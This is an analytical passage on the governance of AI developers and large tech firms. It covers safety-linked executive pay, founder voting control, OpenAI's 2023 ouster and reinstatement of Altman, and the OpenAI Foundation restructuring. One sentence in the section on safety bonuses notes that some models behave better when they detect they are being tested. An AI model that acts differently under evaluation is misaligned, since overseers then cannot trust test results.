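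Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement gives security a 10% weight in Nadella's annual cash bonus. His target bonus was $7.5 million, so the target for security was $750,000. The directors scored his work on security at 140% out of a possible 200%, which made it worth $1.05 million, about 1% of his total pay of $96.4 million. In 2024 he voluntarily gave up a bonus five times as large. Growth in Xbox content revenue had a 15% weight in the same year's targets for his performance stock, which has a target value of $50 million. That is $7.5 million, ten times the target for security.

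The reasons given for the 140% score are mostly about effort, such as devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security. Less than three weeks after that fiscal year ended, Microsoft disclosed that hackers were exploiting a flaw in its SharePoint software to break into customers' servers. The board had time to consider the attack before it published the score in October. Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* reports that Nadella's bonus for the following year was $10.3 million. Weaker Xbox revenue had reduced the bonus, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*.

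Microsoft's experience is typical of companies that pay executives for social goals. *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examined the large American companies in the S&P 100 and found that slightly more than half used environmental, social or governance measures in their chief executive's pay. Where companies disclosed a weight, it was usually only a few percent of total pay, and in almost every case outsiders could not judge whether the measure improved behavior or just added to the chief executive's income. Bebchuk and Tallarita also apply Holmström and Milgrom's argument to social goals, warning that a company that pays for one narrow social goal may neglect others that it does not measure.

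*Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach, Ormazabal and Reichelstein, 2023) found that among more than 4,000 listed companies in 21 countries, the share tying executive pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) measures rose from 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021. Companies that adopted these measures later improved on key ESG outcomes, including carbon emissions, but their financial results did not improve. Companies that already planned to cut emissions may have been more likely to adopt the measures, so the pay may not have caused the cuts. Emissions are also much easier to measure than the risk of an AI accident.

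### What a safety-linked bonus would need

A bonus for avoiding accidents may have to be very large to deter an executive from taking risks. Suppose a head of product can gain $1 million on her shares by skipping a safety review and releasing a model early. Skipping the review raises the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points, and the board would trace an accident to her decision half the time. Skipping the review therefore adds one percentage point to her chance of losing the bonus, so the bonus would have to be at least $100 million to deter her. If the board instead withholds the bonus for skipping the review, and has a 90% chance of finding out, a bonus of about $1.1 million is enough.

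Boards do better to tie executives' pay to safety steps they can check than to the absence of disasters. Useful steps include giving outside evaluators full access, reporting bad test results to the directors within days, and abiding by a safety team's objection until the board rules on it.

Managers can follow almost any checklist without much care, and numerical targets are even easier to game. Wells Fargo pressed its branch staff to sell more accounts to each customer, and the staff opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorized. An AI developer that paid for fewer reported incidents would probably get fewer reports. If it paid for scores on a known safety test, staff could train models to pass the test, and some models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. The people who choose the tests should not work for the managers whose pay depends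 on the results, and the company should reward staff who find a serious problem before release.

The directors who score the results should have little to gain from growth. Under Anthropic's new policy, outside directors receive $325,000 a year in restricted stock units and $100,000 in cash, plus committee fees, so most of their pay depends on the share price. The trustees who elect most of the board have flat pay and no shares.

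Because some harms appear long after a release, a company could hold an executive's bonus for three to five years and pay it only if no concealed test result or ignored warning has come to light. The company should fix the amount in dollars, because deferred shares would gain value as the company grows and so would still reward haste. Like a lender, an executive who is owed a fixed sum gains nothing from extra risk and loses if the company fails.

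Existing clawback policies, which let a company recover pay, would rarely apply to a safety failure. Anthropic can recover pay after a financial restatement, and SpaceX has promised the similar policy that Nasdaq requires. Microsoft's policy also covers misconduct. None of these would clearly apply to an executive who released a dangerous model after honest but careless testing. A contract could name such failures as grounds for recovering pay. It could also let the company cancel unvested shares, which is simpler than suing for money already spent. Wells Fargo's board took back or cancelled about $69 million of chief executive John Stumpf's pay after the accounts scandal, but only once the damage was public.

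A board that orders a safety halt also needs to adjust its executives' other bonus targets. Revenue and operating profit decided 70% of Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's 2025 bonus, so under a similar plan a halt would cut the pay of the executives who carried it out. The directors could adjust the bonus calculation for the revenue lost to the halt, and they should promise to do so beforehand, while nobody knows which product a halt would affect.

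These terms could influence hired executives such as Rao or a head of product, but they would have little effect on a founder like Amodei, whose shares are worth far more than any bonus.

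## Who can remove a chief executive, and what happened when OpenAI's board did

A board that cannot influence a chief executive through pay can still dismiss her. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder's voting power makes that option almost useless. OpenAI's directors had no such obstacle when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within five days they agreed to take him back.

### From votes to dismissal

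Shareholders who want a new chief executive have to work through the board. If most shareholders want to replace the chief executive but the directors don't, the shareholders can nominate rival candidates for the board at the next annual election, and a new board majority can then dismiss the chief executive. Some companies' rules also let shareholders vote directors out between annual meetings.

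Supervoting shares can stop other shareholders from electing a board that would remove a founder as chief executive. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. For every 100 shares in the company, the founder has 100 votes and the others have 90, so the founder chooses the whole board. With this share structure, a founder has a majority of the votes after acquiring more than one-eleventh of the shares.

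A staggered board delays shareholders who want to replace a majority of its directors, because only a third are elected each year. On a board of 12, a challenger who wins every contest gets four seats at the first annual meeting and needs a second meeting, a year later, for a majority. Shareholders can rarely remove the other directors early, because Delaware law normally lets them remove members of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. The chief executive therefore has at least a year to win shareholders back or find a friendlier buyer.

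A charter can also take the decision about the chief executive away from the directors altogether, as SpaceX's does.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

| | Meta | Alphabet | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Mark Zuckerberg, founder | Sundar Pichai, hired manager | Elon Musk, founder |
| Founders' share of the votes in 2026 | 60.8% | 52.7% (Larry Page and Sergey Brin together) | About 82% |
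| Can the board dismiss the chief executive? | Yes, but Zuckerberg can replace the board | Yes, but Page and Brin can replace the board | No, only the Class B shareholders can |

Zuckerberg owns about 13.5% of Meta's total shares. The figures in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) imply that he could sell about 110 million shares, almost a third of his stake, and keep a majority of the votes with just over 9% of the company. The board may nominate only candidates recommended by a committee of independent directors, but those directors need Zuckerberg's votes each year to keep their own seats.

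Meta's other shareholders cannot change this arrangement by voting against it. At the annual meeting in May 2026, they voted on a proposal about the two classes of shares. Attendance figures in the filing that Boardroom Alpha reproduces show that Zuckerberg's shares carried about two-thirds of the votes present, so the proposal would have received about a third even if every other shareholder there had supported it.

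All of Meta's directors now stand for election every year. If the Class B shares fall below half of the total votes, the board will automatically switch to staggered three-year terms, and only the directors will be able to fill vacancies. The directors in office then, whom Zuckerberg will have elected, will decide which of them face the voters first. He could therefore give up his majority and still be protected from an outside challenger for more than a year.

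At Alphabet, neither Page nor Brin has a majority of the votes alone, so they control the company only while they agree. Pichai is easier to remove than Zuckerberg because he has no large block of votes, but in practice his job depends on Page and Brin. The committee that sets Pichai's pay has three members, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), and two of them, John Doerr and Ram Shriram, were among Google's first investors.

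Alphabet's outside shareholders object much more to the founders' extra votes than to the founders themselves. In June 2026 a proposal to give every share one vote received 31% of the votes cast, or an estimated 96% excluding insiders' votes. At the same meeting, Page won re-election to the board by 12.1 billion votes to 254 million, according to Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026). Without his and Brin's votes, he would still have won by about 18 to one.

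SpaceX limits its board's power over the chief executive more than either company does. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a charter under which removing Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive requires a majority of the Class B votes. Musk holds about 92% of those, so he can be removed only with his own votes, as Reuters reported in *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*, carried by Deccan Chronicle. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, and he would have to replace them to reverse the decision, but SpaceX's directors have no power to dismiss Musk.

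Musk could keep this protection with a very small stake. The Class B holders' right to elect most of the directors does not depend on how much of the company they own, and CII objected that it lasts as long as a single Class B share exists. If the other holders kept their roughly 477 million Class B shares, Musk could keep slightly more than that number, sell the rest of his shares, and still choose most of the board and block his own removal with less than 4% of the company. New Class B shares can go only to him, his family and certain entities that the charter permits.

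A SpaceX shareholder cannot put a proposal to a vote without asking Musk for his support. Under the bylaws, the shareholder must hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the shares for six months, and must solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold only about 18% of the votes.

Founders with supervoting shares have sometimes yielded to pressure when their companies ran short of money. In 2019 Adam Neumann, who controlled the office-rental company WeWork, stepped down as chief executive after its planned stock offering collapsed. SoftBank, WeWork's largest investor, then offered him a package reportedly worth up to $1.7 billion, including the purchase of some of his shares, in effect buying control that it could not win by voting. Investors would find it hard to put the same pressure on Musk or Zuckerberg, because SpaceX planned to raise about $75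 billion in its offering and Meta made an operating profit of $83 billion in 2025.

### What founder control does to companies

Economists study supervoting shares by comparing a leader's share of the votes with her share of the ownership. When the gap is wide, she can make decisions whose costs fall mostly on other people. In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found that as the gap widened, outside shareholders valued the company's cash less, chief executives received more pay, companies made more acquisitions that reduced their value, and capital spending added less to shareholder value.

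Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick reached a similar conclusion in *Extreme Governance* (2010). Using a comprehensive list of American companies with two classes of shares, they found that a company was worth more when insiders owned more of it and less when insiders had more votes. To test whether these relationships were causal, they used factors such as whether a company carried a person's name, much as Fich and his co-authors used founder status. The estimates stayed about the same but became statistically less certain.

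Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of the votes and 13.5% of the ownership, the kind of gap that worries these researchers. The finding on pay does not fit him, since his salary is $1. The finding on capital spending is more relevant, because Meta is building enormous data centers at his direction. Neither paper measures harm to people outside the company, which protecting a founder from dismissal could either prevent or cause.

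The evidence on staggered boards is more divided. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen (2005) found that companies with staggered boards had lower market values than comparable companies. But, as with golden parachutes, the companies that sought this protection may already have been in trouble.

Two court rulings in late 2010 allowed a better test of whether staggered boards reduce company value. Air Products, which was trying to buy its rival Airgas, had won three seats on Airgas's staggered board and persuaded shareholders to hold the next annual meeting, and so the next board election, only four months later. A Delaware trial court allowed this, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision weeks later. The rulings weakened and then restored staggered boards at many companies at once. Cohen and Charles Wang (2013) found that share prices moved as one would expect if staggered boards reduced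 value.

Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe (2017) followed companies over a much longer period and found the opposite: company values tended to rise after a staggered board was adopted and fall after it was dropped. They saw the benefit mainly at companies that depend on research or long-term relationships, which describes AI developers fairly well. Yakov Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon (2018) repeated the tests on both sides and concluded that staggered boards had no significant effect on average. Given these mixed results, the average effect is probably small, and the delay matters most in a year when someone is trying to replace the leadership.

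### Why boards that can dismiss rarely do

Boards seldom dismiss chief executives, even at companies without a dominant founder. The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) cites finance professor Lucian Taylor's estimate that about 2% of chief executives at the 500 largest American companies are dismissed each year. Samples that run to 2019 give about 3%, which implies roughly a 14% chance of dismissal over five years.

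A low rate of dismissals could mean that most chief executives are good or that boards are reluctant to fire them. To distinguish between these explanations, Taylor (*Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, 2010) built a model in which a board gradually learns how able its chief executive is and dismisses her when the expected gain from a replacement exceeds the cost of the change. He found that the model matches the actual rate of dismissals only if the average board behaves as if replacing its chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. Such a board at a $10 billion company would keep its chief executive even if it thought a new one would add 1.5%, or $150 million, to the company's value.

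Taylor attributes most of that cost to entrenchment rather than to a real loss to shareholders. Removing the entrenchment would raise shareholder value by 3%, or $300 million at the $10 billion company, if nothing else changed. Taylor warns that other things might change, because shareholders may knowingly accept a friendly board to attract a talented leader.

The balance could be different at a frontier AI developer. If researchers would leave with a dismissed founder, the real cost of replacing her could far exceed Taylor's average, as OpenAI's directors discovered.

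### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior has the right to choose a project, and both she and her subordinate try to find out which projects are good. If she learns enough, she chooses for herself. If she doesn't, she approves the subordinate's proposal, because their interests overlap and choosing blindly could be disastrous. Let E be the chance that the superior informs herself and e the chance that the subordinate does. The subordinate's real authority, the chance that his proposal decides the matter, is

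(1 − E)·e

If a board understands one decision in five well enough to judge it, and its chief executive understands nine in ten, the chief executive in effect makes the decisions that he or she understands and the board does not. That is 72% of all decisions (0.8 × 0.9), even though the board's legal powers are unchanged.

OpenAI's board was poorly informed. Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised that nobody had told her (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Under the model, Altman would have decided most questions at the company simply because the directors knew too little to decide them themselves.

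In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate cannot leave and take the organization with him. Altman could threaten to do nearly that, which gave him a second kind of real authority that depended on other people's willingness to follow him.

### The directors and their reasons

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit had no shareholders and its directors elected their own successors, so no investor could replace them. Microsoft had reportedly committed $13 billion to the company, but it had no seat on the board.

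Three directors had left earlier that year, leaving six. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman. The others were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders who held no equity in the company: Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. These four were just enough for a majority. If the three departed directors had still been on the board, the four would have needed a fifth vote.

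Sutskever had been waiting for such a moment. He had considered his concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his sworn testimony, given in October 2025, that he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to the three outside directors in a disappearing email. He withheld it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

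Much of the memo's evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever acknowledged in the deposition that he had relied on secondhand accounts and had not checked some of them with the people concerned.

At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her, and that problems with "honesty and candor", not any one action, led to Altman's dismissal. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports Murati's complaint that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also criticized how the directors had handled his removal.

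A pattern of small deceptions is a sensible reason for a board to dismiss a chief executive, since directors cannot supervise a company if they cannot trust the chief executive's reports. But a pattern is much harder to explain to outsiders than a single offense. At OpenAI, the allegation also rested largely on the word of executives who expected to keep working there.

### Five days in November

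On Friday, November 17, Sutskever told Altman that the board had dismissed him (Mollman, 2023). The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

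On Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that Altman's dismissal was not a response to wrongdoing or to anything in the company's financial or safety practices. Employees still had no example of what Altman had done. Investors pressed for his return, and he began negotiating with the board.

The directors also briefly discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of the combined company. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement". Sutskever did not know which side had made the first approach. He testified that he was very unhappy about the plan, that the other directors were more supportive, and that it ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Giving OpenAI to one of its closest rivals would have been a far greater use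 of the board's formal authority than the dismissal. The handful of directors had no shareholders to consult, but the merged company would have been worth running only if the staff accepted the deal.

At a meeting that weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her answer is a defensible reading of a nonprofit's purpose, because a charity that exists to make AI safe does not have to preserve a particular company in all circumstances. It was also very unlikely to reassure people whose jobs depended on that company.

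According to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026), Altman texted Murati during his absence to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch.

On Monday, November 20, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, described them that morning as already working there. OpenAI's employees then published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his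 part in the board's actions.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive, but he and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the third seat. OpenAI also agreed to an independent review of what had happened.

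No one could legally force the directors out, so the directors who left were able to bargain over their successors. They kept one existing director on the board, kept Altman off it temporarily, and obtained the review. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the review ended.

### Did money decide the outcome?

Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital at a valuation of about $86 billion, compared with about $29 billion earlier in the year. Ignoring any dilution, an employee with $1 million of equity at the earlier price could expect to sell it for almost $3 million. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

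A Microsoft executive then publicly promised to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined. Signing the letter therefore carried little financial risk for employees, whether the board gave in or the whole company moved. If the staff had gone, the result for Microsoft would have been similar to the license-and-hire deals of later years. It already had broad rights to use OpenAI's technology, so it would have had to pay only for the people.

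Microsoft had tried to protect itself before OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023. In a 2022 email, Nadella complained that Microsoft was spending so much money on OpenAI and yet did "not have control of destiny", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He wanted a new agreement that would also give Microsoft OpenAI's know-how. Microsoft had no vote on Altman's removal, but its contracts and computing power let it make the directors' formal authority nearly useless.

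Money does not explain everyone's behavior, however. The outside directors, who had no equity, dismissed Altman and later agreed to his return. Sutskever did own equity, yet he initiated the dismissal. He stood by his role when he testified in 2026 and said of the company, "I didn't want it to be destroyed." Employees could have signed the letter because they feared losing their workplace and project, or because refusing became awkward once most of their colleagues had signed. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many employees were thinking mainly of their shares.

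### Or did the board fail to explain itself?

The alternative reading is that the directors lost because they never made their case. Employees heard an accusation without details, followed by a list of things it did not concern. Shear, whom the board had chosen to run the company, reportedly said he would leave unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing. Even people who knew the evidence did not defend the decision, including Murati, who had supplied much of it but signed the letter.

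Sutskever testified in a deposition that the process was rushed and the board was inexperienced. He had not expected employees to cheer, but he had also not expected them to feel strongly either way. The law firm WilmerHale, which carried out the independent review, also found that the board had moved quickly, without warning key partners, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The summary is better evidence about the procedure than about Altman, because it is short, the new board commissioned the review, and OpenAI did not publish the full report.

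An explanation might not have been enough to keep Altman out. The accusations have since become public in great detail, some of them under oath, and he still runs the company. But by then the employees had settled the matter, and the company had become many times more valuable under his leadership. The same accusations might still have divided the staff if the board had explained them on the first day.

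Travis Kalanick, the founder of the ride-hailing company Uber, held supervoting shares but resigned in June 2017 after five large investors demanded it. More than 1,000 employees, less than a tenth of the staff, signed a petition for his return, but he did not come back. Two conditions differed from OpenAI's. The investors' reasons were clear from months of public reports about sexual harassment at Uber and an outside investigation into its culture, and no rich partner was offering to hire the whole workforce. Because both conditions differed, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

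Each reading explains part of what happened. The share sale and Microsoft's offer made a mass departure affordable, and those pressures would have existed however well the directors had explained themselves. But their silence probably turned a divided staff into an almost unanimous one. If half the employees had stayed, Microsoft could not have reproduced the company, and the directors could have kept Shear or found someone else. On this account, the board could have changed its explanation more easily than anything else.

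A chief executive who learns that the board is preparing to dismiss him may try to stop it. Sutskever kept the discussions secret because he expected Altman to do so, and each additional person the directors consulted could have warned him. A board can reduce that risk by making some preparations long before it considers a dismissal. It can routinely brief a successor, choose a law firm that reports only to the outside directors, and require executives to bring concerns about the chief executive to those directors in writing. It can also write the terms of employee share sales so that buyers can't withdraw because the chief executive changes. In November 2023, such terms would have let OpenAI's employees judge the dismissal without worrying about losing money from their share sale.

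## Nonprofit control: the OpenAI Foundation

The nonprofit whose directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 still controls OpenAI. It took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025 and now holds its power through a special class of shares in the operating company. OpenAI's leaders had planned to end its control, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, pressed them to keep it. The terms the attorneys general negotiated affect whose consent is needed to buy OpenAI, replace its directors or change its mission.

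### The 2024 plan

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary, and investors' returns were capped, at up to 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. Any profit above these caps belonged to the nonprofit.

According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, news broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to remove the nonprofit's control and take billions of dollars in equity. Press reports put the stake under discussion at 7%, worth about $11 billion at the valuation investors agreed to the following month. Bret Taylor, the chairman, said the board had discussed equity for Altman but had not settled on a figure. In December, OpenAI announced that a public benefit corporation would run the business while the nonprofit hired its own staff to do charitable work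 in health care, education and science.

In 2023 Altman owned no shares and answered to directors whom no investor could replace. Together, the two proposals might have given him shares worth billions of dollars and had him answer to a board elected by shareholders, some of whom had pressed for his return. He also sat on the nonprofit's board, which had to approve the change, so he had a personal interest in its decision.

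OpenAI publicly argued that it needed to restructure to raise money. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, it wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit structure, according to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* in Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the restructuring. Obsolete also counted $26.6 billion that OpenAI might have had to return to investors if it did not change its structure. The economist Luigi Zingales replied that capping investors' returns at 100 times the money invested hardly limits fundraising, and that the real purpose of the restructuring was to escape the duty to benefit humanity.

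OpenAI's later fundraising casts doubt on the claim that nonprofit control itself was the obstacle. The company finished raising more than $100 billion in March 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, while a nonprofit still appointed every director. By then the profit caps were gone and the nonprofit had less say in running the business, so investors may have objected more to the caps and the nonprofit's greater say than to nonprofit control itself.

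### Opposition and reversal

The broadest opposition came from Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of charities, civil-rights groups and labor advocates that grew to more than 60 organizations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Former OpenAI employees and lawyers made the legal case in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. They pointed out that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most human work, benefits everyone, and that building AGI is only a means to that end. They argued that control over how the company develops AGI is therefore one of the charity's most important assets, and that the directors would breach their duty by giving it up.

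Unlike these groups, the attorneys general could block the plan. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9, 2024, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. She examined who would control the company and whether the nonprofit would receive a fair price.

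In February 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest in OpenAI. Press reports the month before had valued the stake the nonprofit might receive for giving up control at about $30 billion. The directors unanimously rejected Musk's offer and said OpenAI was not for sale, but the bid made it harder for them to argue that $30 billion was a fair price.

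On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said the decision resulted from serious deliberation, talks with civic leaders, and contact with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Jennings. The accounts are compatible, but the attorneys general probably had the decisive influence, since OpenAI could have ignored the civic leaders.

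Opponents thought the May announcement did not go far enough. Not For Private Gain objected that the directors of an ordinary PBC would have to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests, whereas the old subsidiary had to put the mission first. The attorneys general won a partial concession in October. The new company's directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, but they balance it against other interests in all other decisions.

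Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the three arrangements.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Managed it | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the directors and must approve certain decisions |
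| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% of the equity, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26% of the equity, plus a right to more shares |

Obsolete argues that the final deal gave OpenAI most of what it had wanted from the start, and that employees and the press mistook it for a defeat. Not For Private Gain calls the deal a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan, though still a loss for the public. They differ mainly in emphasis, with Obsolete giving most weight to the lost profit caps and Not For Private Gain to control over safety. Control matters more than the caps for the executives' incentives. Under the 2024 plan, a majority of shareholders could have sold the company or chosen its board without the nonprofit's agreement.

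### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Greg Brockman, claiming that they had manipulated him into giving the money and had then turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. By the trial in spring 2026, he was claiming breach of charitable trust, seeking restitution, and accusing Microsoft of helping with the breach. If he had won, the court could have forced OpenAI back into its nonprofit form, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk loses blockbuster OpenAI suit as jury says too late*.

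The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to The Verge Today (2026), the time limit barred both the charitable-trust claim and the restitution claim, and the case against Microsoft failed along with the charitable-trust claim. The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. She cited "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

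The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict does not settle how far a charity may go in handing its business to investors. It leaves enforcement mainly to the two attorneys general, elected officials who had already chosen not to object.

### What the Foundation must approve

The Foundation's power comes from Class N common stock, which it alone holds and which carries the sole right to appoint OpenAI's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on October 27, 2025, sets out the main rights. The memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing.

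| Decision | Must the Foundation agree? | Must it first give California's attorney general 21 days' notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a director of the operating company | Only the Foundation can do it | No |
| Remove a director | No; the Foundation can act alone, but so can two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, within limits | No |
| Sell the company | Yes, in writing | Yes |
| Sell a material part of its assets | Yes, in writing | Only if control changes |
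| Change the company's mission | Yes, in writing | Yes |
| Create new shares that vote on directors | Yes, with an exception for Class B stock | Only if this materially weakens the Class N rights |
| Set executives' pay | No | No |

The Foundation's power to remove directors is weaker than OpenAI's description suggests. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors with two-thirds of their votes, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. With the stakes held in October 2025, a removal the Foundation opposed would need about 90% of the other shareholders' votes, and Microsoft could block it. That threshold falls as OpenAI sells new shares and the Foundation's percentage shrinks. Shareholders could then remove a director for putting the mission ahead of their returns, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

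The Class B exception lets the company authorize more Class B stock, and issue it to pay for acquisitions, without asking the Foundation. Buying another company with shares could therefore dilute the Foundation's ordinary votes, though not its right to appoint directors.

The 21 days' notice gives the attorney general time to investigate, with experts whom the Foundation must pay for, and to go to court if he thinks the directors are breaching their duty to the charity. It does not give him a veto. The period begins only when the notice contains all the material facts. OpenAI's directors discussed merging with Anthropic over a single weekend in November 2023, but a merger that changed control of the company could not happen that quickly now.

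The Foundation's control has other gaps. Neither list covers a license-and-hire deal like Windsurf's. The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N stock, although it would have to justify that to the attorneys general as good for the mission.

The consent right over the mission is weaker than it seems because the mission's legal wording is so general. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. But the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the tax filing does not change. The certificate calls for AGI that benefits all of humanity, and a leader could cite that goal to justify a quick release as easily as a halt.

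### Pay and dismissal

The memorandum requires OpenAI's operating company to have a compensation committee made up entirely of independent directors, so Altman cannot sit on the committee that would decide whether to give him shares. The Foundation has no right to approve the committee's decisions, and the committee could promise Altman a large payment on a change of control without notifying the attorney general. The Foundation would have to agree to a sale, but by then Altman might already have a contract that rewarded him for seeking one.

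This protection will matter more if OpenAI lists its shares. American stock exchanges normally require a company to have a majority of independent directors on its board and to have independent directors set executives' pay. They exempt a "controlled company", in which one holder has more than half the votes for directors. The Foundation's sole right to appoint directors would probably qualify OpenAI for the exemption, but the memorandum would still bind OpenAI.

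The operating company's board decides whether a director counts as independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, and the board must find no relationship that could compromise the director's judgment. Critics think the board has applied this test generously. Obsolete, citing the watchdog project the OpenAI Files, points to three directors whose businesses buy from OpenAI or could profit from its growth: Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*), and both banks are OpenAI customers.

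If all five failed the test, independent directors would be a minority of the operating company's board. A stock exchange would probably consider the two bankers independent. Under Nasdaq's rule, a director who runs a customer company normally loses independent status only if its payments exceed 5% of the recipient's revenue, and OpenAI takes in tens of billions of dollars a year. A customer's chief executive has little reason to favor higher pay for Altman. The relationship would matter more if the board were considering a safety halt, which could take away a product the director's own company relies on.

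The rules for dismissing the chief executive also changed in October 2025. Dismissal now requires the votes of two-thirds of the operating company's nonemployee directors, according to an analysis by the Columbia law professor David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. If nobody has left, the operating company's board has eight nonemployee directors, including Vélez and Vince, so six must agree to dismiss Altman and any three can block his dismissal.

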